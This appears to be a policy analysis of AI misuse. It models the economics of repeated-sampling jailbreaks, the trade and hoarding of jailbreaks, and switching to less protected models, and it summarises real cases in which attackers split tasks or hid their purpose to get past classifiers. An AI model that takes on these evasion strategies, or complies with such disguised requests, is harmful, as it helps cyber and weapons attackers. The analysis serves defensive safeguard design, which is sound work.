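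The trial by Hong and colleagues therefore probably understates what a novice could do with current models. But it may overstate real-world success, because participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and didn't have to hide. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

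The trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which fits the view of Jia and colleagues that basic skills come quickly. Hong and colleagues had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make that task hard. But almost nobody in either group completed the whole sequence in eight weeks.

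### Many novices or a few trained people?

Some analysts conclude from this evidence that AI gives a little help to a very large number of novices, while others conclude that it gives a great deal of help to a much smaller number of people who already have training.

The written trials show that the first group gains knowledge, including people with no scientific background. The laboratory evidence suggests that the practical gain from mid-2025 models was small, with a success rate at most a few times that of people using the internet alone. This fits the first conclusion well, provided that the practical gain from newer models is also small.

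Evidence for the second conclusion comes mostly from written tests. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students to plan steps towards a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the specialists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans had flaws that made them unworkable.

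A trained biologist can ask an AI model precise questions, spot many of its wrong answers and test the rest in the lab. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange described viruses that scientists had designed with AI to infect bacteria, some of which worked better than the best natural ones. That work used specialised biological models and skilled laboratory staff, so it is better evidence of what trained people can do with AI than of what novices can do with a chatbot. Moulange, who co-wrote the 2024 scheme by Rose and colleagues, thinks safety testing has focused too much on novices and too little on attackers in the middle tiers.

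The danger AI adds through a group of attackers depends on the group's size, its members' starting chance of success, and how much AI raises that chance. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm without AI, and 100 trained people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of successes is then 0.01 from the novices and 0.1 from the trained people. If AI multiplies each novice's chance by 1.4, it adds 0.004 expected successes. If it doubles each trained person's chance, it adds 0.1. The novices' chance would have to rise elevenfold to add as much. But with a million novices, the same 1.4-fold increase would add 0.4, which is more than the trained people add.

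Nobody knows the real size of either group, and the two overlap. One country produces 131,500 new biology graduates a year, so people with some training aren't rare, and a model that helps students learn faster would turn more novices into sub-experts. On present evidence, the second conclusion deserves at least as much weight as the first, because the trained group starts much closer to success and the written tests suggest that it gains as well.

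How much AI helps trained people in practice remains largely unmeasured. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more, but 84% of their participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the comparison included few trained people. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting laboratory trials of expert uplift now. These will be harder to run than trials with novices, because the tasks must be difficult even for trained biologists and still safe to perform. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that a task most people can finish without AI can't reveal any uplift.

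## What does cheap sampling change for each tier of attacker?

Analysts rank attackers by money, skill, staff and time, but a sampling attack mainly needs money, and often only a little. If attempts are cheap enough, an individual might get nearly the same answers as a criminal organisation, and the tiers would then be a poor guide to who can get past a safeguard.

### A budget example

This example is illustrative, and its numbers don't describe any real model. It uses the simple growth formula from earlier,

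failure rate = (1 + N/b)^(−a)

with a = 0.4, b = 20 and a price of one cent per attempt. Feng and colleagues found that the exponent for common attacks is often below 1, so 0.4 is plausible. With these values, a single attempt succeeds on about 2% of requests.

Three attackers each spend their whole budget on one request. The first has $500, which is within RAND's lowest tier. The second has $10,000, RAND's limit for an individual professional hacker, and the third has $1 million, its limit for well-known criminal groups. They first face a weak safeguard with the values above, then a strong one. The strong safeguard cuts every attempt's chance of success 10,000-fold, which raises b to 200,000.

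| Budget | Attempts | Success, weak safeguard | Success, strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50,000 | 96% | 9% |
| $10,000 | 1 million | 99% | 51% |
| $1 million | 100 million | 99.8% | 92% |

Against the weak safeguard, having 2,000 times as much money raises an attacker's success rate by only four percentage points, because even the poorest attacker can afford so many attempts that more would add little. The strong safeguard widens the gap between tiers, because the poorest attacker runs out of money while extra attempts would still make a large difference. The richest attacker still succeeds on nine requests in ten, and a state-sponsored group with $10 million would succeed on 97%.

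The pattern doesn't depend much on the exponent. With a = 0.2, the three success rates are 79%, 89% and 95% against the weak safeguard, and 4%, 30% and 71% against the strong one.

In the formula, raising the price per attempt from one cent to ten has the same effect as cutting every per-attempt chance of success to a tenth. At ten cents, which is close to what FAR.AI paid in July 2026, the $500 attacker would still succeed on 89% of requests against the weak safeguard. A safeguard therefore gets weaker as models get cheaper. If the price per attempt falls tenfold, the developer has to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed to keep the same protection.

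The example can't represent a safeguard that stops the top tier, because its formula assumes that more spending always brings more success. If some requests fail on every attempt, success levels off even for a state. The formula also assumes that the company does nothing while one customer makes 100 million attempts.

### Recognising the right answer

An attacker who gets past the safeguard many times still has to decide which answer to trust. Suppose 50 attempts produce detailed answers, and 15 of those are correct. Someone who can't tell them apart and picks at random has a 30% chance of choosing a correct one. A specialist who pays the same for the answers, but discards nine in ten of the wrong ones and none of the right ones before picking at random from the rest, has about an 81% chance. Buying more answers doesn't improve the first person's odds, because the wrong answers increase in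 proportion to the right ones.

This advantage shrinks when a computer can do the checking. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software weakness. The weakness was previously unknown, and a test program could automatically confirm whether each exploit worked. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios. The run that solved the hardest task took about three hours and cost about $50, or roughly $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

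Heelan concludes that the number of tokens a group can buy may soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. Heelan's target was much smaller and simpler than the equivalent part of a web browser, so the cost for a major product could be far higher. But the two models he tested are now about a year old.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar difference between fields. On cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt let the best models reliably complete work that takes a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about 2 hours. On a set of health questions, where the models had little feedback, extra tokens soon stopped helping. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found much smaller gains on health questions than on cyber tasks. At the prices Heelan paid, 50 million tokens cost about $50,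 so an individual could afford the larger budget too.

The difficulty of checking answers protects more in biology than in cyber, because confirming an answer in biology may take weeks of skilled laboratory work. A novice can ask a second model to check the answer, or look for agreement among several models. This helps with random mistakes but not with errors that the models share. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues could compare several leading models, yet they often scored lower than the best model alone. The trial's organisers also warn that even specialists can no longer reliably judge what the models produce, so the specialist's advantage may shrink as the questions get harder.

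Jailbreaking makes a strong model's answers only slightly worse, at least on short questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defined this loss as the fraction of a model's original accuracy that jailbreaking removes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured it for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

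The loss was larger on reasoning-heavy questions than on recall questions. It averaged 40% in a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 had to carry out a longer task. All five question sets were multiple choice, and the scores came from the best of ten ways of asking, so an unskilled attacker would probably lose more.

### Projects that need many answers

A serious project usually needs more than one answer. If it needs 20, and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. To have an even chance of getting all 20, the attacker needs about a 97% chance of getting each.

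The next table applies this to the budget example, where each attacker now has to pay for all 20 answers out of the same total. The lower figure in each range is the chance if the attacker splits the money equally among the answers, and the upper figure is the chance if the whole budget were available for each one. The true chance lies between them, because an attacker can spend money left over from the easy answers on the hard ones.

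| Total budget | All 20 answers, weak safeguard | All 20 answers, strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4–41% | Almost 0% |
| $10,000 | 41–77% | Almost 0% |
| $1 million | 87–96% | 0.2–18% |

The gap between attacker tiers now appears even against the weak safeguard, and the strong safeguard stops most attackers who have $1 million. A safeguard that often fails when tested on single requests may therefore still hinder a long project.

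These figures assume that the difficulty of one answer is unrelated to the difficulty of the next. In practice, requests from the same project resemble each other, so an attacker who finds one easy may find most easy. The chance of completing the set would then be closer to the chance of getting a single answer.

A universal jailbreak removes most of the obstacle because it replaces 20 searches with one. A universal jailbreak that barely meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold would fail on about five of the 20 questions, and each of those might need its own search. That is still far less work than running all 20 searches, so developers have good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as a separate and more serious problem.

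When an AI agent carries out the steps itself, its chances of success at each step multiply in the same way. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covered an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. (CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre.) According to TechInformed, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that would mean about a 93% chance of success per step. Raising that to 98% would bring the chance of completing the whole attack to just over 50%.

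Repeated attempts also help in a simulated network attack. At a success rate of one in ten, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one complete attack. But the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it.

On a real network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan also notes that an attacker can search for an exploit in private and use it later, but moving through someone else's network requires decisions that can't be undone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the attacks models could run in March 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading systems on realistic networks and found that results varied widely between runs and that the systems struggled with long chains of steps after breaking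 in. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

### Sharing a jailbreak or keeping it

Most of the cost of a jailbreak is in finding it, because copying it costs almost nothing. A low-resource attacker who obtains a universal jailbreak from a high-resource one therefore benefits from a search that only the high-resource attacker could afford.

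Such help is already for sale. In 2024, *Malla* found criminal AI services priced at $5 to $199, compared with $399 for malicious code from traditional sellers. The security company ReliaQuest describes a broader trade in jailbreaks, discounted accounts and lists of models with few restrictions. In June 2026, ZeroFox, another security company, found a seller on the messaging service Telegram who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models. ZeroFox found no offers for Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, though both were then very new.

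Criminal AI services may not work as advertised. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that earlier ones largely failed to deliver what they promised. On the forums it monitored, people asking for Claude jailbreaks learned that easy public ones were no longer available. Members also complained that developing new ones was expensive because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts.

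Timm and colleagues similarly expected copied jailbreaks to work less well because companies patch the exact text once it circulates widely. The underlying idea often still works after someone adapts it, so attackers who can adapt it get more use out of existing jailbreaks than those who can only copy and paste.

There is a precedent for hacking tools passing from one tier of attacker to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a collection of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. A customer of a surveillance company had it first, then a suspected Russian espionage group, and finally criminals in China who were after money. Google doesn't know how the collection spread, but suspects a second-hand market. The security company iVerify called this one of the most significant examples it had seen of spyware-grade tools reaching large-scale crime (The Hacker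 News, 2026).

An inherited jailbreak of a closed model is likely to stop working much sooner than an inherited phone exploit, unless the AI company fails to notice it. Apple had already fixed the weaknesses in newer versions of its software, but the exploits still worked on phones whose owners hadn't updated them. An AI company, however, can fix a closed model for every user at once.

This gives the finder a reason to keep a jailbreak secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on when attackers should use what they have found, expresses the choice as a formula. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. Meanwhile, models become more useful to attackers. The essay assumes that the value of misuse grows by one unit each time the models' capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value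 of waiting Δ months is then

value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best time to wait is

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ

or no time at all if this is negative. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. With a half-life of three months, there is almost no reason to wait. With six months, the attacker should wait a little over four months, which raises the expected value by 22%. With a year, the best wait is about 13 months and raises the value by 90%.

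The result depends on a half-life that nobody has measured well. The essay cites an estimate that secret software weaknesses survive for a median of about five years, but companies can patch hosted models much faster. The formula also ignores an attacker's need for money now, so it describes a patient government better than a gang that wants to be paid this month. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence of this.

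Selling a jailbreak is risky for the same reason. If a seller has 100 customers, and each has a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak or being caught with it, the chance that it gets out is 87%. The seller can avoid this by selling the model's answers instead of the jailbreak itself. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a paid criminal service called Kriminal. Researchers traced its core abilities to xAI's Grok, although Kriminal's makers deny that it is a jailbreak built on another company's model.

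Hoarding probably keeps the strongest jailbreaks away from poor attackers for a while, but they can still buy access. A company then has one suspicious customer to find, the seller, instead of hundreds, and closing the seller's accounts could cut off all the buyers.

### Moving to a less protected model

An attacker can avoid the best safeguards by using any other model that is capable enough. In the budget example, someone with $500 could raise their chance of success from 9% to 96% by switching from the strongly protected model to the weakly protected one. If the two models were equally capable, the stronger safeguards would do almost nothing to stop this person.

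*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as a race over which comes first. The attacker may give up or settle for something less severe, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model that complies. Check Point Research found forum members already recommending companies they considered less restrictive. The models FAR.AI tested in July 2026 differed enough to make such advice valuable.

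Nobody counts an attacker's attempts on an open-weight model, and the attacker may need very few. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two such models in mid-2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with that model and $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

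How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind. AISI put the lag in cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The gap was wider on some of the hardest work. The Decoder reports that in the joint British and American tests of July 2026, the leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved any. These tests covered only cyber, so the lag in biology could be different.

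Criminals complained about open-weight models in early 2026. Check Point Research quotes a seller of hacking tools who found running one locally "more of a burden than something productive". Forum members estimated that a good private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. Those discussions predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and some were about much older models. Skilled users also help others get started. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found forum posts explaining how to set up open-weight models without restrictions.

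The newest models are harder to run at home. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter-class model. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model that size needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A poor attacker would have to rent computers or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company could keep records.

Moonshot also says it reduced this model's hacking ability before release. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* shows that the model's refusals are easy to get past, but the reduced ability could still limit what attackers can do with it once they have. Someone with the money and skill might train the ability back in, though how much that would cost is an open question.

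A strong safeguard on a closed model mainly limits access to abilities that less protected models don't have yet. In cyber, the closed model's lead currently lasts months. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses, but the developer can't extend the lead by improving its own safeguards.

### The individual

Repeated sampling helps an individual with a few hundred dollars mainly against models with weak safeguards. From those models, the person can get many of the same answers as a richer attacker, at least one at a time. Against a strong safeguard, the requests that succeed are mostly the easiest ones, which are often the least useful for a serious attack.

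After that, lack of knowledge becomes the main limit. The security company Sophos found that people on criminal forums who could buy access to AI models still asked each other for help with basic set-up. In biology, the individual also has to do the laboratory work.

There is good evidence that individuals can get past weak safeguards, but the evidence on how much harm follows is much weaker and mostly concerns novices. An expert working alone can check the model's answers and may be as dangerous as a small team.

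### The small group

A small group with $10,000 can pay for a longer search, but it gains more from combining skills, since one member can automate the attempts while another judges the answers. In the example, the group gets about half of the single answers it seeks even against the strong safeguard, but without a universal jailbreak it has almost no chance of getting 20 unrelated answers.

The group still needs accounts that stay open long enough to complete the search, and each new member might make a mistake or inform the police. Its chances depend heavily on whether it has a real specialist. This assessment is largely inferred from the separate limits on money and skill, because the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues scored people individually. A trial that paired a programmer with a biologist would test it more directly.

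### The criminal organisation

Among cyber attackers, a criminal organisation probably gains the most from cheap attempts. It can afford the search, has people who can use the results, and can check many of those results by computer. It can also spread its requests over many accounts and sell access to what it finds. If Heelan is right about tokens replacing hackers, a mid-sized gang could soon produce exploits at a rate that used to require a much larger staff.

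Detection remains a serious obstacle, because the AI company may notice the search and the victim may notice the break-in. A gang that wants a quick profit may find it cheaper to use stolen passwords instead. The direction of the change is fairly certain, because the exploit experiments and the underground market both support it, but its size is not. Biological weapons differ because they offer most criminals little profit.

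### The state programme

Safeguards do least to stop a state programme, which also has the least need for the model's answers. It can pay experts to develop an attack that adapts to each response, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. When Zhu and colleagues tested that method on 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. The method reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Anthropic has since strengthened its defences, but a state could pay experts to search for a new attack.

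A state with money but few specialists could gain much more from cheap sampling than one with an established weapons programme. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme could buy any number of attempts, but it would still need people who could judge the answers and act on them.

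A state would also have a reason not to send those attempts to a foreign company, since the requests would reveal what the state's scientists don't know. Running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids that risk, even if the model is several months behind the best ones. This part of the assessment is the least certain, because states hide their methods and their failures.

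## Who has been caught misusing AI models?

The tiers describe potential attackers, and they can be checked against real cases of misuse that AI companies have caught and reported. The most detailed recent report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

### A lone hacktivist

In spring 2026, a politically motivated French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacker wanted to expose people connected with one political movement. They broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and students' applications. They then published a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up the movement's supporters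 by name.

Claude helped write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. AI agents also scouted targets and checked each other's findings. By headcount, this attacker belongs in RAND's OC1 or OC2, but the results look more like OC3, which describes ten professionals working for months. Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the person was beforehand, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the model.

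The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. FAR.AI's prices apply to attackers who pay for their own answers, but the hacktivist paid nothing, and the traffic blended in with the key owners' own. With stolen keys, a poor attacker can make as many attempts as a rich one until somebody notices. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, so it is unknown whether the hacktivist needed many attempts.

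### A criminal group

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to release it. Several suspected affiliates, each with their own tools, used Claude to find exposed credentials, break in and sort through what they found. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

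AI mainly helped the group work faster. In one breach, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered, and they left the details to the AI. Most of the break-ins started with stolen credentials, which required no new hacking technique. Anthropic does not indicate that the group had to repeat refused requests.

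Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from basic prompts to systems of several AI agents. In an earlier case that CyberInsider summarised, a financially motivated attacker used such a system to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

### A Russian espionage group

The most capable hackers in Anthropic's report were Russian spies. The company's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a state hacking group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. They stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

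The group already had custom tools, and Claude helped maintain them. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Learning to detect a tool normally gains defenders some time, because the attacker has to make a new one, but automation shortens that delay. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group met many refusals. It says its own investigators found all three of these hacking operations, but doesn't explain what first drew their attention.

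### A weapons cell in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote the guidance software, another did research, and a third reviewed the code.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no session revealed all of it. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the group made, so we can't tell how much persistence helped.

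The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours members were asking Claude why. Anthropic found the group while investigating suspected weapons work and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. By then the group had built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, so losing its accounts may only have slowed it down.

The group already had hardware and relevant expertise and used AI to fill one gap, so this was not a case of a model moving novices into a higher tier.

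### Scientists with a possible weapons use

The biological cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. One researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on avian influenza. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain or help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher hid their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, which is different from sending one refused request thousands of times.

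Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged most of the help to be clerical and reported no resulting harm. It discovered the activity in May 2026 but doesn't say how.

In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering a virus, which led investigators to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had written software that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. For these users, changing models was easier than trying the same one again.

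All these people would count as sub-experts or experts, which fits the view that trained users deserve more attention in safety testing. The lack of novices among the cases is much weaker evidence for it, because a novice who openly asks for a weapon is likely to be blocked at once, and Anthropic chose these cases partly to show how hard it is to judge a scientist's purpose.

### Influence operations

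OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers covert propaganda from Russia and Iran. The Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They seem to have written much of its published research themselves.

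The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Such requests contain little that would trigger a refusal. OpenAI still rated the operation's impact as Category 5, making it the first operation it had disrupted at that level. An earlier Russian campaign built around a fake think tank in Israel reached only small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The harm from these operations depended more on whether people believed and repeated the material than on what the model could do.

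### Did anyone need thousands of attempts?

None of these cases clearly involves a sampling attack. Where the reports describe how people got past safeguards, the methods are mostly ordinary. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers had posed as students or researchers. In Anthropic's report, an Iranian developer of surveillance software split projects into pieces that each looked harmless.

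Claude had refused nine in ten of that developer's openly malicious requests. The requests it didn't refuse may have been milder, so this doesn't show that repeating the refused ones would have worked. Splitting up the work made the safeguards less consistent, so the developer had little reason to keep resending the original requests.

Much fraud doesn't require a jailbreak. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a network in Cambodia that also used a chatbot for romance fraud.

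The case closest to a sampling attack involved an AI company that wanted to copy Claude. Anthropic normally hides its models' full reasoning because competitors can use it to train their own models. The company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a much larger operation. At ten cents per attempt, the search would have cost about $1,200, which is little for an AI company and which many individuals could afford.

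The copying campaigns also show how many requests a rich organisation can send. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At the peak they sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 a day per account. The 100 million attempts in the earlier budget example are therefore plausible. But most of these requests concerned tasks such as software engineering, and the same number of requests for help with weapons would probably have attracted attention much sooner.

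### Which models did they use?

Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no misuse of its strongest classes, Fable and Mythos, except in one case of illicit distillation. This means training a model on another model's answers without permission to copy its abilities. That case is probably the one involving Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Zhipu first targeted Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when the safeguards got in the way. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

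This is some evidence that strong safeguards push people towards other models. However, Fable was new in June 2026, so people had little time to try misusing it before the period ended in August. The public never had access to Mythos, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse of both models.

The hacking cases show that attackers didn't need the strongest model available to do serious harm. If a developer puts its best protection only on its newest model, attackers may still be able to do such harm with an older one.

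### How well do the tiers hold up?

Anthropic argues that criminals and states now have access to the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in intent. It says investigators can no longer tell who was behind an attack from how sophisticated it was. These cases suggest that a single person can carry out a sophisticated attack, and the Defense Science Board had already warned that crude attacks can come from states.

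At least two members of one espionage operation in China were undergraduates, similar to the talented student in Magic's safety policy. One of the operation's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new software weaknesses in a month, though finding new weaknesses is a capability that the board's scheme assigns only to Tier III and above.

But similar methods don't prove equal ability. The Russian group had custom tools and followed a state's priorities, while the ShinyHunters affiliates largely took what they could find. Anthropic also has no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI, so its claim that these campaigns would previously have required whole teams rests on judgement rather than measurement.

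In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the ability to get AI agents and tools to work together, called orchestration, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration is still a skill, so tiers that rank actors by skill may need updating more than replacing. The skill may soon become less scarce, because anyone can download software that does much of the coordination.

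The older distinction between low-resource and high-resource actors fits weapons work better. Software can't supply a laboratory or a rocket motor, and neither the Yemeni group nor the biologists started from nothing.

### What detected cases leave out

Threat reports can only include people a company has caught. Suppose 100 careless people and 100 careful people misuse a model, and the company catches 60 of the careless ones and five of the careful ones. Careless people would then make up about 92% of those caught, but only half of those misusing the model.

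The company then chooses which cases to publish, which can bias the sample in the opposite direction. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones, so an amateur who gave up after an hour is unlikely to appear. Readers therefore can't use the number of state-linked cases in a report to estimate how much misuse comes from states.

Analyses that start from a whole set of accounts give a better sense of proportion than five alarming examples. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search missed any activity the company couldn't link to those institutions.

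John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that it is safe to assume all attackers now use AI in some way. If he is right, the published cases are a very small sample. They include almost no one who runs open-weight models on their own computer. A consultant in Mali, for example, used Claude to design a national surveillance system, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

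A company that catches someone misusing its model may still see only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. For example, researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, but nobody knows how many similar operations went unreported.

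These gaps make the lack of sampling attacks in the reports hard to interpret. Thousands of refusals should be easy to notice, so companies should catch many of these attacks if they are common on closed models. But a company that quickly stops one has no dramatic case to publish, and a company has good reason not to describe one that worked. The reports are therefore fairly good evidence that attackers often manage without repeated attempts, but poor evidence of how many try them.

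### Predictions about a first major attack

Threat reports also contain little about events that haven't happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published in October by Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the assumption that terrorists have carried out a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with the help of AI. It then examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. The paper describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions about how the first real one may occur, worded so that events could prove them wrong.

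Making predictions beforehand avoids a weakness of the threat reports, whose publishers choose cases after they know how each one turned out. It also allows for attackers no company has detected, including those who use open-weight models. But predictions about how an attack will unfold can't be scored until one happens. All nine would then be scored on a single event, and an unusual attack could make sound reasoning look wrong. People would also have to agree that AI had made a real difference, which is hard to establish even when investigators have the attacker's conversations with the model.

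None of the cases in Anthropic's report is such an attack. The hacking cases caused serious harm, but the hackers' motives were money, espionage and political exposure. The closest case to terrorism was the Yemeni rocket, which is a conventional weapon and so falls outside the kinds of attack that Casper and colleagues consider.

Some analysts expect AI to matter most in more familiar kinds of violence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will pick up AI tools as these become part of everyday software, and that the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. It lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The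 Yemeni case supports that argument, and Anthropic has since added classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development.

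## Which safeguards stop which attackers?

The attackers in the threat reports used different resources, from stolen keys to thousands of fraudulent accounts. Safeguards also differ in what they require of an attacker, which may be more attempts, more time, more accounts, a convincing identity, or knowledge that the model doesn't have. An attacker may have plenty of one of these but be short of another, so the same safeguard can stop one tier of attackers and barely slow another.

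GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, describes five current practices. Developers filter the model's training data, train it to refuse, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release. Testing shows how strong the other four need to be, but doesn't stop attackers directly. The review covers misuse by non-state actors, and its list leaves out the security of the model's weights (its learned parameters), which matters most against states.

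The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Much of the comparison below therefore rests on worked examples with assumed numbers.

### Raising the number of attempts

Refusal training and classifiers both lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so they multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past the model's training and one in 50 gets past the classifier. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 5,000 gets past both.

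The model and the classifier probably don't fail independently, because a disguise that fools one may also fool the other. If one in ten of the wordings that fool the model also fool the classifier, p is one in 1,000, and the search takes a fifth as many attempts as simple multiplication would predict. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes developers combining safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy known as defence in depth. The combination is strongest when the layers fail for different reasons, so a second classifier trained on the same examples adds less protection than a measure that doesn't depend on the wording, such as a limit on accounts.

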